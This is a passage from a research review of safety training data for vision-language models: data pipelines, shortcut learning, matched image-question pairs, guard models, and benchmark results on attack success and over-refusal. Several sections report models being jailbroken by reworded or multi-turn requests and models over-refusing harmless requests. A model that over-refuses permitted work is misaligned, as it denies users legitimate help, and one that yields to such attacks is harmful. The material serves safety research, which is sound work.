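| 1,000 | 18.75% | 96.73% | 26.04% | 58.5% |
| 5,000 | 4.46% | 40.00% | 1.89% | 64.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.53% | 6.54% | 0.38% | 63.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.5% |
| 90,000 | 1.49% | 0.00% | 0.75% | 70.0% |

Most of the safety gain came between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Going from 30,000 to 90,000 made almost no difference, and the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench rose slightly, probably by about six answers out of 672. The pattern was similar with PPO, although with 5,000 examples the attack success rate on the harder AdvBench was still 85.77%.

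Zong and colleagues used SFT on only about 3,000 VLGuard examples to bring ASR near zero on several tests, whereas DPO on 1,000 SPA-VL examples barely changed MM-SafetyBench results. The data sets, training methods and scoring all differed, so these results do not establish how many examples refusal training needs in general.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. A hundred examples average fewer than two for each of the 53 subcategories, so larger samples bring more variety as well. They usually mean more training steps too.

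#### Question types

To test variety on its own, the researchers kept the amount of training data at about 10,000 examples and changed the type of question.

| Question type | MM-SafetyBench ASR | AdvBench ASR, harder version | HarmEval, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3.72% | 24.04% | 2.26% |
| Hard questions | 3.87% | 11.54% | 0.75% |
| Harmful statements | 3.87% | 5.00% | 8.70% |
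| All three | 2.53% | 6.54% | 0.38% |

The mixture did best on two of these tests and came close on the third. It led by only a little over one percentage point on MM-SafetyBench, much less than the 16-point fall from increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Variety mattered more on the harder AdvBench, where training on easy questions alone left the attack success rate at 24.04%. Models trained on a single type also had different weaknesses. The one trained on statements resisted the harder AdvBench best but gave the most unsafe answers on HarmEval.

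#### Answer variety

Varying the source of the answers had a larger effect, again with about 10,000 examples.

| Source of answers | MM-SafetyBench ASR | AdvBench ASR, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 9.67% | 65.38% |
| Five relatively safe models | 6.55% | 35.00% |
| Five least safe models | 6.70% | 60.77% |
| All twelve models | 2.53% | 6.54% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that diverse answers are critical. However, if both answers in a pair come from very safe models, the pair seldom includes an example of what to avoid, and if both come from unsafe models, it seldom includes a good alternative. More of the benefit could therefore come from a clearer contrast between the two answers than from having twelve sources.

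*SPA-VL* also reports conflicting figures for the same full mixture. The mixture's rate of unsafe answers on HarmEval is 0.38% in the comparisons of scale and question type but 6.11% in the comparison of answer sources. Its ASR on ordinary AdvBench requests is either 5.77% or 0.58%. The large differences above don't depend on these figures, but small differences between groups deserve little weight.

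#### Why more of the same does not remove a shortcut

Despite SPA-VL's size, a model trained on it was still sensitive to changes in wording. Chen and colleagues tested a LLaVA model trained with PPO on 30,000 SPA-VL examples, enough to bring ASR close to zero on the researchers' own tests. A single change of wording raised ASR on unsafe SPA-VL questions from about 12% to nearly 30%, and repeated attempts raised it above 60%. On safe questions, one change roughly doubled over-refusal, from 39% to 79%. Even 39% is high for a model whose helpfulness had improved by GPT-4's ratings.

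The way Zhang and colleagues generated the questions may have contributed. They noticed that the easy questions usually started with one of two words, and added the harder versions partly to make the data more varied. This improved their test results, but one opening word still dominated the data set.

Adding more examples from the same source does not stop a model from learning a misleading pattern. If an opening word predicts the right response 89% of the time in 3,000 questions, it will do so about as often in 30,000, and the model will have more practice at using it. Developers would need to break the pattern, for example by giving safe and unsafe questions the same range of openings. More data mainly helps when a model has seen too few examples to learn the behaviour at all, as seems to have been the case when SPA-VL training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

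### Refusals that depend on the colour or size of a picture

Current models also react to image features unrelated to harm. In their September 2026 study of blank pictures, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts with and without an image, and also compared prompts that both had an image, changing one property of the image at a time. The prompts in this second comparison were harmless but sounded sensitive, and their text stayed the same.

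| Change to the image | Model | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| White to black | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +22 points |
| Blank to a typed caption about a landscape | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +30 points |
| Blank to a typed caption about a landscape | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 points |
| Blank to a typed caption about a landscape | GPT-4o mini | +1 point |
| Small blank square to a large one | Qwen3-VL-8B | +16 points |

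A model should not refuse more often because a blank picture is black instead of white. It could sensibly be more careful whenever a user attaches a picture, since people may attach pictures more often in sensitive situations, but that reason does not depend on the picture's color. Zhang and colleagues cite a related result by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026), in which the refusal rate was 73.1% with a red circle on part of a scene and 41.8% with a white circle in the same place.

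Larger images also take up more of the model's input, so the researchers tested whether length explained the result for Qwen3-VL-8B by replacing each picture with neutral text that took up as much input. The model refused 86% of the prompts with the largest picture, but 54% with the same amount of text, the same as with nothing added. In the three commercial models that refused more often with the picture, an instruction to ignore it removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase.

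Nobody can yet trace these reactions to particular training examples. Chen and colleagues could count the words in VLGuard, a public data set, and test models trained on it. Zhang and colleagues could only observe how finished models behaved, and they say that these observations cannot confirm a mechanism or link the effect to safety training.

In a comparison of three generations of Qwen models, a blank picture changed the refusal rate by 8 points in the oldest (not statistically significant), 1 point in the next and 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. Differences in safety data may explain the larger effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the developers may also have changed the architecture and the ordinary training data.

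The model may have learned to treat pictures as a warning sign because they accompanied unsafe requests too often in the safety data. Another possible explanation is that images happen to push a model's activations towards refusal, as D'Incà and colleagues observed. This could happen without any unsafe pictures in training. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same requests, with a property such as background colour linked to refusal in one copy's data and assigned at random in the other's.

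## How are unsafe image-question pairs generated at scale?

Models learned shortcuts from VLGuard and SPA-VL partly because of how the questions in those data sets were produced, so the design of a generation pipeline affects what a model learns. A risk-first pipeline starts with a category of harm, or a harmful text, and then finds or generates a picture to match. An image-first pipeline starts with a picture and then produces an unsafe request that the picture could support. In both, models now do most of the writing, drawing and checking.

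### Starting with a harm

Suppose a developer wants examples of a mild, invented category, unsafe use of ladders. A risk-first pipeline might proceed like this:

1. **Taxonomy.** The developer lists the category under a broader heading, household accidents.
2. **Scene description.** A language model writes "a person on the top step of a stepladder, reaching for a ceiling lamp", along with many variations.
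3. **Image.** An image generator draws the scene, or a search finds a photograph that resembles it.
4. **Question.** A VLM writes something the person might ask, such as "How can I reach a bit further to the left?"
5. **Safe answer.** Another model advises the person to climb down and move the ladder, and explains why.
6. **Filter.** Other models check that the question is harmless alone but risky with the picture, and that the answer deals with the ladder.

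A mistake at any stage can spoil the pair. If the generator draws the person on the lowest step, the warning is unnecessary, and training on the pair encourages over-refusal. If the question mentions the top step, the pair has visual leakage, meaning the text reveals a danger that only the image should show.

With more serious harms, developers also have to get around the generators' own refusals.

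*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a risk-first data set with two pictures for each question. Models extracted harmful elements from existing safety benchmarks, wrote a harmful question about two objects, and replaced the objects' names with references to the pictures. An image generator drew the objects, and a VLM then improved the descriptions for a second attempt. In one example, the pictures show a camera and a bedroom, which together suggest secret filming.

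Human experts and GPT-4o sorted the resulting pairs. Pairs whose wording still showed dangerous intent became the 4,000 training examples, and those with neutral wording became test examples. Much of the training set therefore probably has visual leakage, though the test set is cleaner. Fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B on the training set and 500 ordinary examples reduced its attack success rate (ASR) on several safety tests and slightly raised its average accuracy on five general tests.

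The training answers describe the pictures and reason about the danger before responding. To test the effect of this style separately, Ding and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's refusals to match it. They then tested whether InternVL2.5-8B responded appropriately to the paired scenes from Zhou and colleagues, such as the walkway and the cliff edge.

| Safety training | Safe scenes handled correctly | Unsafe scenes handled correctly | Average |
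|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.67% | 3.00% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard, original answers | 63.33% | 60.33% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard, reasoned answers | 88.33% | 35.44% | 61.9% |

The reasoned answers reduced over-refusal but made the model miss more dangers. The average barely changed, so the model had become less cautious but no better at telling the scenes apart. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the average fell from 63.2% to 57.1%. Ding and colleagues attribute the limited results to VLGuard's simple unsafe elements, which give a model little practice in reasoning about how a picture and a question relate.

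Starting with a harm lets developers control coverage. If they have too few examples of a rare danger, they can generate more, including scenes that people seldom photograph. But the pipeline can't cover harms missing from its list. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which describes the MMDS dialogues, starts with 60 subcategories of harm and produces 348 malicious intents, on average fewer than six per subcategory. Generating more dialogues from these intents can vary the pictures and wording but won't add new aims.

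### Starting with a photograph

Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios*, criticise risk-first data for relying on synthetic pictures and on risks chosen in advance. The first criticism does not apply to every such data set, since SPA-VL uses pictures from the web. Their alternative begins with 10,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each photograph, Gemini 1.5 Flash does the following:

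1. It looks for a hidden danger, such as the risk of fire in a bookshop.
2. It names an activity that is usually harmless but would be dangerous there, such as using a heater.
3. It turns the activity into a remark a user might make, leaving out anything that reveals what is in the picture.
4. It names the type of risk that the picture and the remark create together.

This process produced 39 scenarios, which Qu and colleagues grouped into 12 categories. They then used keywords from each scenario to find more pictures in LAION-5B and write more remarks. Another VLM, InternVL2.5-78B, checked that the pictures were real photographs, that each picture and remark was harmless alone, and that the combination led to the stated risk. The finished set has 35,610 pairs. The researchers inspected 500 pairs by hand and found that all met their requirements.

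The second stage resembles a risk-first pipeline because it searches for pictures that fit scenarios already on a list, but that list came from photographs.

The pipeline also produces bad answers by giving the model the remark without the picture and asking for encouragement. The remark is harmless alone, so the model has no reason to refuse, but its encouraging reply becomes dangerous once the picture is added. For the safe answer, the pipeline gives the model the picture, the remark, and a description of the risk.

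Starting with photographs reveals dangers that a content policy might not mention, such as slipping on ice or getting lost in a forest. It also produces an uneven data set, with 2,785 pairs about getting lost and only 107 about invasion of privacy. Drugs and gambling are missing because the picture and the text each had to be harmless alone. The list of dangers also depends on what people choose to photograph, so a different collection would produce a different list.

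All the pairs are unsafe by design, so developers would need to add safe ones to keep a VLM from warning people about harmless activities, such as an ordinary walk in the woods.

On a 500-pair test set, Gemini 1.5 Flash responded safely to only 22% of the pairs and GPT-4o to only 9%. Both were much better at judging answers supplied by the researchers, with Gemini right 95.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.2%. The example of the photographer on the railway track shows the same gap between judging and answering. Gemini's judging score may be inflated because the model was used to help create the data. The only other model to score above 90% was InternVL2.5-78B, which was used to filter the data.

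#### Testing a data set by training a judge

Qu and colleagues also propose a way to compare safety data sets. They fine-tune the same model on each one to judge whether responses are safe, then test these judges on other data sets. A judge that has learned only the quirks of its training data should do poorly on data from other sources.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and training sets of equal size. The table shows the judges' accuracy. Ch3Ef is another data set with safe and unsafe answers. SIUO contains images and text that are unsafe only when combined, and MSSBench contains the paired scenes from Zhou and colleagues.

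| Judge trained on | Ch3Ef | VLGuard | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ch3Ef | Not tested | 5.97% | 13.17% | 37.00% |
| VLGuard | 22.19% | 15.34% | 12.87% | 33.17% |
| Qu and colleagues' data | 29.59% | 26.25% | 21.56% | 30.25% |

The new data did best on three of the four sets but worst on MSSBench, which tests the kind of situational danger the data was meant to cover. All the scores are very low, given that choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" at random would be right about half the time. The judge trained on VLGuard scored only 15.34% on VLGuard's own test set, so the training may not have worked properly. These results are therefore weak evidence that one data set is better than another.

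In a separate experiment, the researchers used more of the COCO photographs to increase the number of risk types from five to 20, expanding the training data to 5,000 examples each time. The judges became more accurate on other data sets as the number of types increased. This supports the case for variety, although the experiment measured how well a model judges danger, not how often it refuses unsafe requests.

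### SafeAtlas-VL: from 238 million images to labelled conversations

SafeAtlas-VL combines the two approaches. Wang and colleagues used a taxonomy of harms to select pictures from an enormous existing pool, then had models write requests based on what each picture showed.

The pool combined web images with pictures from seven image generators. Models wrote the generators' prompts by expanding existing collections of risky prompts and by rewriting 500,000 general-purpose ones to introduce a danger while keeping the original subject, setting and style. Using several generators reduced the chance that one generator's visual style would dominate.

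#### Matching pictures to descriptions of harm

A short label such as "theft" matches only some of the pictures that might be relevant. GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 therefore wrote ten keyword phrases and more than 150 scene descriptions for each subcategory, which together made up the more than 8,480 texts that CLIP compared with each picture. The relevance of a picture, I, to a subcategory, u, was its best match among that subcategory's texts:

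rel(I, u) = max sim(I, t), over all texts t in T_u

Here T_u is the set of texts for the subcategory. The pipeline assigned each picture that passed the 0.3 threshold only to its most relevant subcategory. If a photograph of a speeding driver scored 0.34 for traffic offences and 0.31 for physical harm, the pipeline would file it under traffic offences alone. This keeps the records simple, but they don't show that one picture can support several kinds of unsafe request.

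#### Writing and checking requests and answers

For each picture, a randomly chosen VLM from the Gemma, Qwen or GLM families wrote four requests, two from ordinary instructions and two from instructions meant to overcome the model's refusals. Each request received four answers: one written under strict safety instructions, one with no special instructions and two intended to be harmful. Each picture therefore yielded up to 16 request-answer pairs.

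A different model checked that each request referred to its picture and fitted the harm category, and that the answer addressed the request. Wang and colleagues do not describe a test for visual leakage like the one in *ContraSafe-VL*, which discards a question if the text alone reveals the danger. Many of the requests may therefore be recognisably harmful without their pictures.

The final training set contains 228,727 judgements of images, 528,916 of requests and 745,641 of answers.

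#### Five safety levels from three judges

Three guard models classified the requests and answers. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 also take the image as input and use only the labels safe and unsafe, so the three models can produce 12 combinations of labels.

The judges often disagreed. Wang and colleagues grouped the 12 combinations of verdicts into five levels, because a majority vote would have discarded the information in those disagreements. To choose the groups, they ran the judges on labeled validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL and calculated how often each combination corresponded to an unsafe example.

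| Level | Requests labelled unsafe in the validation data | Answers labelled unsafe in the validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The two core levels require all three judges to agree, which is a problem for pairs that are dangerous only because of how the image and question combine. Qwen3Guard receives only the text, so it would probably rate the question about reaching further to the left as safe even if the picture shows someone on top of a ladder. That would keep the pair out of the highest level, however dangerous it was. A guard model trained on these labels may learn to treat such pairs as less certain than pairs with openly harmful text.

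For images alone, the two models that had to agree on a label were GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o.

### What the guard models gained

Wang and colleagues used the data to train guard models based on Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The whole model first learned to output the safety level and harm category. The researchers then froze it and trained small additional components, one of which estimates the probability, p(ℓ), of each level ℓ from 1 to 5. The average level and the final risk score are:

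μ = Σ ℓ p(ℓ)

s = 100(μ − 1) / 4

If a guard assigns a probability of 60% to level 4, 30% to level 5 and 10% to level 3, the average level is 4.2 and the risk score is 80. A developer can choose the score above which to block a request.

The researchers tested the guards on 11 tasks outside the data set. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items the guard flags.

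| Guard model | Seven tasks with images | Four text-only tasks | All 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 79.7% | 83.7% | 81.2% |
| SafeAtlas Guard 2B | 79.1% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 75.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| ProGuard 7B | 74.1% | 79.8% | 76.2% |
| LLaVAShield 7B | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 45.1% | 74.4% | 55.7% |

The 8B guard beat the best competitor by about four points on tasks with images. Although the 8B guard's training data had no text-only examples, it also did slightly better on text than Qwen3Guard, which averaged 82.5%. However, the 8B guard was trained partly on Qwen3Guard's labels.

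The comparison favoured the new guards because the researchers chose a separate risk-score cut-off for each benchmark, using its validation data where available, while most competing guards used their built-in decision rules. A simpler version that chose one of the five levels, without a continuous score, averaged 77.9% to 78.7% across all 11 tasks, only one or two points above GuardReasoner-VL's 76.8%.

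Keeping the disputed examples made a much larger difference. Guards trained only on the two core levels averaged about 68%, roughly ten points below those trained on all five. The core-only guards also had less training data and no ambiguous cases, so the improvement may come from harder examples as well as finer labels. Increasing the model size from 2 to 8 billion parameters added less than one point.

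#### Diminishing returns from more data

Wang and colleagues also trained guards on different fractions of the data. Average F1 rose with every increase in data at all three model sizes, but adding the second half of the data, roughly 750,000 judgements, helped much less than adding earlier judgements.

The pattern was similar when SPA-VL's training data grew from 30,000 to 90,000 examples. In both cases, the added examples came from the same pipeline as the earlier ones, with the same harm categories and judges. Even though the curve flattened, guards might still improve with different kinds of unsafe pairs, such as more pairs whose danger comes from combining harmless parts. Label errors could also limit the gains from adding more examples of the same kind.

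#### Better guards do not mean better refusals

A guard placed in front of a VLM can block unsafe requests, but it does not change the VLM itself. Wang and colleagues did not use SafeAtlas-VL to train a VLM that answers users, so their results do not show that the dataset would improve a model's own refusals. To use it for refusal training, a developer would have to remove the deliberately harmful answers or treat them as rejected examples.

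*ContraSafe-VL* collected answers to each query from nine VLMs. It trained two reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, and combined their scores to choose a preferred answer. It then picked the rejected answer at random from the other eight.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average safety score across eight benchmarks from 71.5% to 87.1%. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B started at 92.0% and fell to 90.5% after the same training. Adding preference optimisation with SPA-VL raised its score to 95.3%. Imitating generated answers can thus make an older model much safer, but it may not help a model that already responds safely to most of the tests.

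### Generating whole conversations

A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages. The first may ask what a picture shows, and later ones may gradually reveal the purpose. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), for example, contains dialogues in which each question is harmless alone and the unsafe intent is apparent only when the questions are read together. Training data for such cases needs a believable sequence of messages and pictures that fit the conversation.

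In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built MINT-Safe, a training set of 11,270 dialogues averaging four turns and 1.53 images each. Their pipeline is risk-first because it starts from harmful goals, which they took from three existing data sets, including SPA-VL. One model planned the conversation, another played the user and could request new pictures from an image generator, and a third replied.

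Several judge models then checked each dialogue, and the pipeline kept only those that every judge approved. SafeAtlas-VL instead keeps disagreements as a sign of uncertainty. Human reviewers checked a 10% sample of MINT-Safe and agreed with the judges 86% of the time. The filter still missed some obvious faults. In one published example, the user repeats a question word for word and then offers to help the assistant, apparently because the model playing the user switched to the assistant's role.

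#### Refusal practice before reinforcement learning

MINT-Safe also includes 500 single questions with refusals. Of these, 300 are harmful requests from SPA-VL, and the other 200 ask for health or financial advice. Zhu and colleagues based this part on the experiment in which LLaVA learned to refuse harmless medical questions. The advice answers recommend consulting a professional.

They first fine-tuned each VLM on these 500 pairs, then used reinforcement learning on 7,000 of the dialogues. At each turn, the model produced eight answers, and InternVL3-78B scored them for helpfulness and safety. The reward for a dialogue was:

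r = Σ α_t (0.1 h_t + s_t)

Here h_t and s_t are the helpfulness and safety scores for turn t. The weight α_t is larger when the eight answers differ in safety and their average safety is low. Training therefore concentrates on turns where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes helps.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the eight-turn dialogues in *SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark that expands the same harmful requests into conversations of different lengths. The helpfulness column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the original model's, excluding ties.

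| Training | ASR | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.92% | 50.0% |
| Safe RLHF-V | 42.15% | 57.2% |
| SPA-VL | 30.90% | 33.5% |
| MINT-Safe | 28.06% | 63.2% |

Training on SPA-VL, which has no multi-turn dialogues, reduced the attack success rate almost as much as training on MINT-Safe, but the two differed more in helpfulness. Zhu and colleagues also measured over-refusal in LLaVA-NeXT-7B on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests. The refusal rate was 8.5% before training, 17.5% with SPA-VL and 7.5% with their method.

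These comparisons changed the training method as well as the data, so it's unclear from them how much the dialogues contributed. Changing the reward alone had a large effect. With equal weight on every turn, ASR was 29.46%, but GPT-4o preferred the model for helpfulness only 27.4% of the time. A version that emphasised the least safe turn cut ASR to 10.40% and was preferred for helpfulness 52% of the time. Developers who care most about preventing harmful answers might prefer that version to the one in the table.

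#### Conversations that respond to the model

Stored conversations are also limited because the next message stays the same whatever the VLM says. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) therefore uses a second model to write follow-up messages during training. If the VLM refuses one version of a request, the next message can respond to that refusal.

The pipeline expands single questions into dialogues of up to ten turns. It keeps a dialogue for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only if every answer meets a safety threshold and the answers are helpful on average. This produced 12,934 dialogues for SFT, followed by 2,000 for reinforcement learning with the adaptive messages. The reward combines the average score with the score of the worst turn, so one dangerous answer lowers the reward even if the others are good.

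For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average safety score on multi-turn tests rose from 24.66% to 64.89%. Hu and colleagues created most of those tests by converting existing benchmarks into dialogues with much the same pipeline as the training data, so the model could score lower on unfamiliar conversations. On single-turn tests, the score rose from 56.21% to 83.64% after supervised fine-tuning and to 87.89% after reinforcement learning. Most of the single-turn improvement therefore came before the model trained on conversations that adapted to its answers.

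## Can matched examples teach a model to judge image and question together?

A model can learn to refuse many generated unsafe image-question pairs by using only the picture or only the question. This approach fails when the picture and question are each harmless alone but unsafe together. Some researchers therefore build matched examples that differ only in the picture or only in the question but call for different responses.

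### How models handle harmless-looking combinations

In 2024, *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* introduced the SIUO benchmark to test such combinations. It has 167 cases written by hand and another 102 produced with help from GPT-4o, covering nine areas such as self-harm, privacy and religion. The safety filters of two commercial models, used to check that the inputs looked harmless, passed about 95% of them.

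Human judges then rated 15 models on the handwritten cases. GPT-4V had the highest share of safe answers, at only 53.29%, and 13 models scored below 50%. GPT-4V often stayed safe by refusing without giving useful advice. Gemini 1.5 and LLaVA-34B gave fewer safe answers but more that were both safe and helpful.

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 17 models, the newest from late 2025. They paired 8,187 real photographs with questions, and people labelled each photograph, each question and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material mentions a harmful subject in order to educate or inform, and models should normally help with such material.

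The models had to label the combinations. With borderline cases counted as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 score among the models, at 74.6%. Human annotators scored 91%, but this is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the correct label.

Palaskar and colleagues plotted the results by type of combination for five of the models. Accuracy was about 90% when the picture, the question and the combination were all unsafe, but 20% to 55% when only the combination was unsafe. Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time.

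In 34% of its errors on image-question pairs, the model had correctly labelled both the image and the question when it saw them separately. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that these failures come from combining the two, not from poor vision, which slightly overstates the evidence. A model could mistake a rooftop for a garden terrace and still correctly label a photograph taken from it as safe, so a correct label doesn't prove that the model noticed the drop.

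Better instructions helped only the weaker models. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe the picture, summarise the question and then assess them together, its F1 score rose from 45.8% to 54.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell slightly, from 65.3% to 64.3%.

Most of these experiments tested labelling, but the researchers also measured refusals in two models. When told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe requests and 62.4% of borderline ones. When told to be helpful, it refused 53.9% of unsafe requests and 10.4% of borderline ones. The instruction changed how cautious the model was overall, which is a poor substitute for judging each request.

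### Why a matched pair is more informative

Consider two photographs and two questions:

| | "How can I practise running here?" | "What is the weather like here?" |
|---|---|---|
| **A clean walkway** | Answer | Answer |
| **The edge of a cliff** | Warn | Answer |

Suppose a model trains on only two of these combinations, learning to warn about running at the cliff edge and to answer the weather question about the walkway. It could get both right by warning whenever the photograph shows a cliff, or whenever the question is about running. It could also rely on differences in the photographs' colour or lighting, or in the questions' wording.

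Pairing the running question with the walkway rules out warning about every running question, because the same question now needs an answer. The model could still warn about every cliff, until the cliff is also paired with the weather question. Only a rule that depends on both the picture and the question fits all four combinations.

Pairs with the same question therefore discourage shortcuts based on wording, such as those that models learned from VLGuard, while pairs with the same picture discourage shortcuts based on the scene. If a data set has only one kind of pair, a model can still learn the other kind of shortcut.

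Average accuracy can hide a model's failure to judge image and question together. A model responds correctly in three of the four cases if it warns about every cliff, warns about every question on running, or answers everything without a warning.

### Three ways to build matched pairs

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) edit out the feature that makes a picture unsafe. *ContraSafe-VL* keeps the question the same and changes the picture. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) write two questions for the same ordinary photograph, one the model should refuse and one it should answer.

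| | Helbling and colleagues | *ContraSafe-VL* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The safety policy and most of the picture | The question | The picture |
| What changes | The unsafe feature | The picture | The question |
| Matched pairs | 1,510 | 10,115 | 710 |
| Final checks | One model, then the researchers | A vote among three models | Three checks by one model |
| What they trained | Small image classifiers | Three VLMs | Two VLMs |
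| Over-refusal after training | Not reported | 6.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.3% and 7.0% |

The over-refusal rates come from different tests, so their similarity means little.

#### Editing out the unsafe feature

Helbling and colleagues began with unsafe pictures from LLaVAGuard, each with a written policy and an explanation of how the picture violated it. GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for removing the problem, such as a weapon or blood, and an image-editing model carried it out. The researchers edited only from unsafe to safe because an unsafe picture usually has one feature to remove. A safe picture can be made unsafe in many ways, and those edits looked less realistic.

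The editing model often changed the wrong thing. To catch such mistakes, GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions on each edited picture, some about details that should have changed and others about details that should have stayed the same. This check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then rejected 23% of the remainder by eye:

(1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.22

Only about 22% of the attempts produced a usable edit, and some of those were different edits of the same picture.

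The finished pairs were harder for VLMs to classify than the original LLaVAGuard pictures. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 68.1% to 63.1%. The most common mistake across models was to call both pictures in a pair safe. LLaVA-1.5 made more mistakes when its image encoder gave the two pictures similar embeddings. Some failures may therefore begin in the image encoder, and training the language model alone might not correct them.

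The researchers used the pairs to train linear probes, simple classifiers that work on an encoder's embeddings. They started with 2 to 32 images per class and added edited versions of the unsafe ones. Adding these improved classification of unseen LLaVAGuard images, although part of the gain could come from having more training examples.

Since every edited picture in the set is safe, a model could also learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. That shortcut would not have helped on the unedited test pictures, but it could cause trouble if a developer used the pairs for refusal training. The data contains no user questions, and the researchers did not train a VLM to refuse. Their results support using matched pairs to teach a classifier which visual feature matters, but that is only part of judging a request.

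#### Keeping the question and changing the picture

*ContraSafe-VL* reduces the problem with editing traces by making some unsafe pictures safe and some safe pictures unsafe. For example, if a request to plan an event is paired with a photograph of a riot, an edit might turn the riot into a street festival.

Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the editing instructions and checked the results for visible flaws. Three models then voted on whether each question was safe, once with the original picture and once with the edited one. The researchers kept a pair only if the vote was safe for one picture and unsafe for the other.

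A separate test measured how much the pictures affected the safety of the questions. A VLM rated each question from 1 (least safe) to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as safe. The matched questions averaged 3.84 without a picture, 4.26 with the safe picture and 2.51 with the unsafe one. Adding the picture to SPA-VL's questions changed their average only from 2.79 to 2.95. The pictures in the matched pairs clearly matter, though an average below 4 without a picture suggests that some of the questions sounded unsafe on their own.

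The researchers trained on these pairs with two losses. The first is ordinary DPO. The second compares two pictures for the same question and answer:

L = −log σ(β[r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)])

Here q is the question, y is the preferred answer for picture m, and m′ is the other picture in the pair. As in DPO, r measures how much more probable the answer is than it was in the frozen starting model. The function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Training makes running tips more probable with the walkway than with the cliff, and does the reverse for a warning.

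To compare preference data, the researchers first fine-tuned each VLM on the same *ContraSafe-VL* answers, then trained it on either their own preference data or one of four other sets. The table shows the share of safe answers, both averaged over eight benchmarks and on VLSBench alone, whose text was written to hide the harm. The "best alternative" is the highest score from any of the four other sets.

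| Model | Average: untrained, best alternative, matched | VLSBench: untrained, best alternative, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5%, 95.5%, 96.9% | 80.1%, 92.4%, 96.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8%, 96.1%, 96.9% | 81.9%, 92.6%, 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0%, 95.3%, 96.4% | 95.3%, 95.5%, 98.3% |

The matched data led by only about one percentage point on average, but by three to four points on VLSBench, where using the picture matters more. The researchers also report less over-refusal than with the other preference data. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the over-refusal rate averaged 6.26% across two sets of harmless requests with sensitive pictures.

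Training Qwen2-VL-7B without the pairs and the second loss gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. But this also removed 20,230 of the 53,101 training examples, and in another experiment a model trained on a 30,000-example subset had a higher over-refusal rate, at 8.46%. The smaller data set could therefore explain part of the difference.

A second comparison is more convincing. The researchers kept the number of pairs the same but replaced each opposing picture with a random crop of the preferred one, so the two pictures differed without a deliberate change in safety. The original pairs again gave a better balance. This suggests that the model benefits from seeing the feature that changes the right answer, not only from training on two versions of a picture.

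The safety scores need more caution. SingGuard-8B, one of the models that voted on the training labels, also judged the answers. It rated 91.16% of untrained Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to SIUO as safe, whereas Ding and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, found only 22.15% safe. One possible reason is that advice such as running tips looks harmless unless the judge considers the cliff. SingGuard rated 98.19% of untrained Qwen3-VL-8B's answers as safe, which left only about three unsafe answers to correct. Results from such a lenient test are weak evidence of whether matched training solves the problem SIUO was built to expose.

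#### Keeping the picture and changing the question

Lee and colleagues looked for unsafe questions to fit ordinary photographs in COCO. For each photograph, Qwen3-VL-32B either declined or wrote a question that sounded harmless but became dangerous with the picture. It also wrote a refusal, an ordinary question about the picture and a helpful answer. The same model then checked the question alone, the visible source of danger, and the question and picture together.

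| Stage | Photographs remaining |
|---|---|
| Examined | 122,218 |
| Model wrote an example | 8,211 |
| Question was harmless alone | 4,967 |
| Source of danger was clearly visible | 4,059 |
| Combination was harmful | 710 |

The yield was:

710 / 122,218 ≈ 0.0058, or 0.58%

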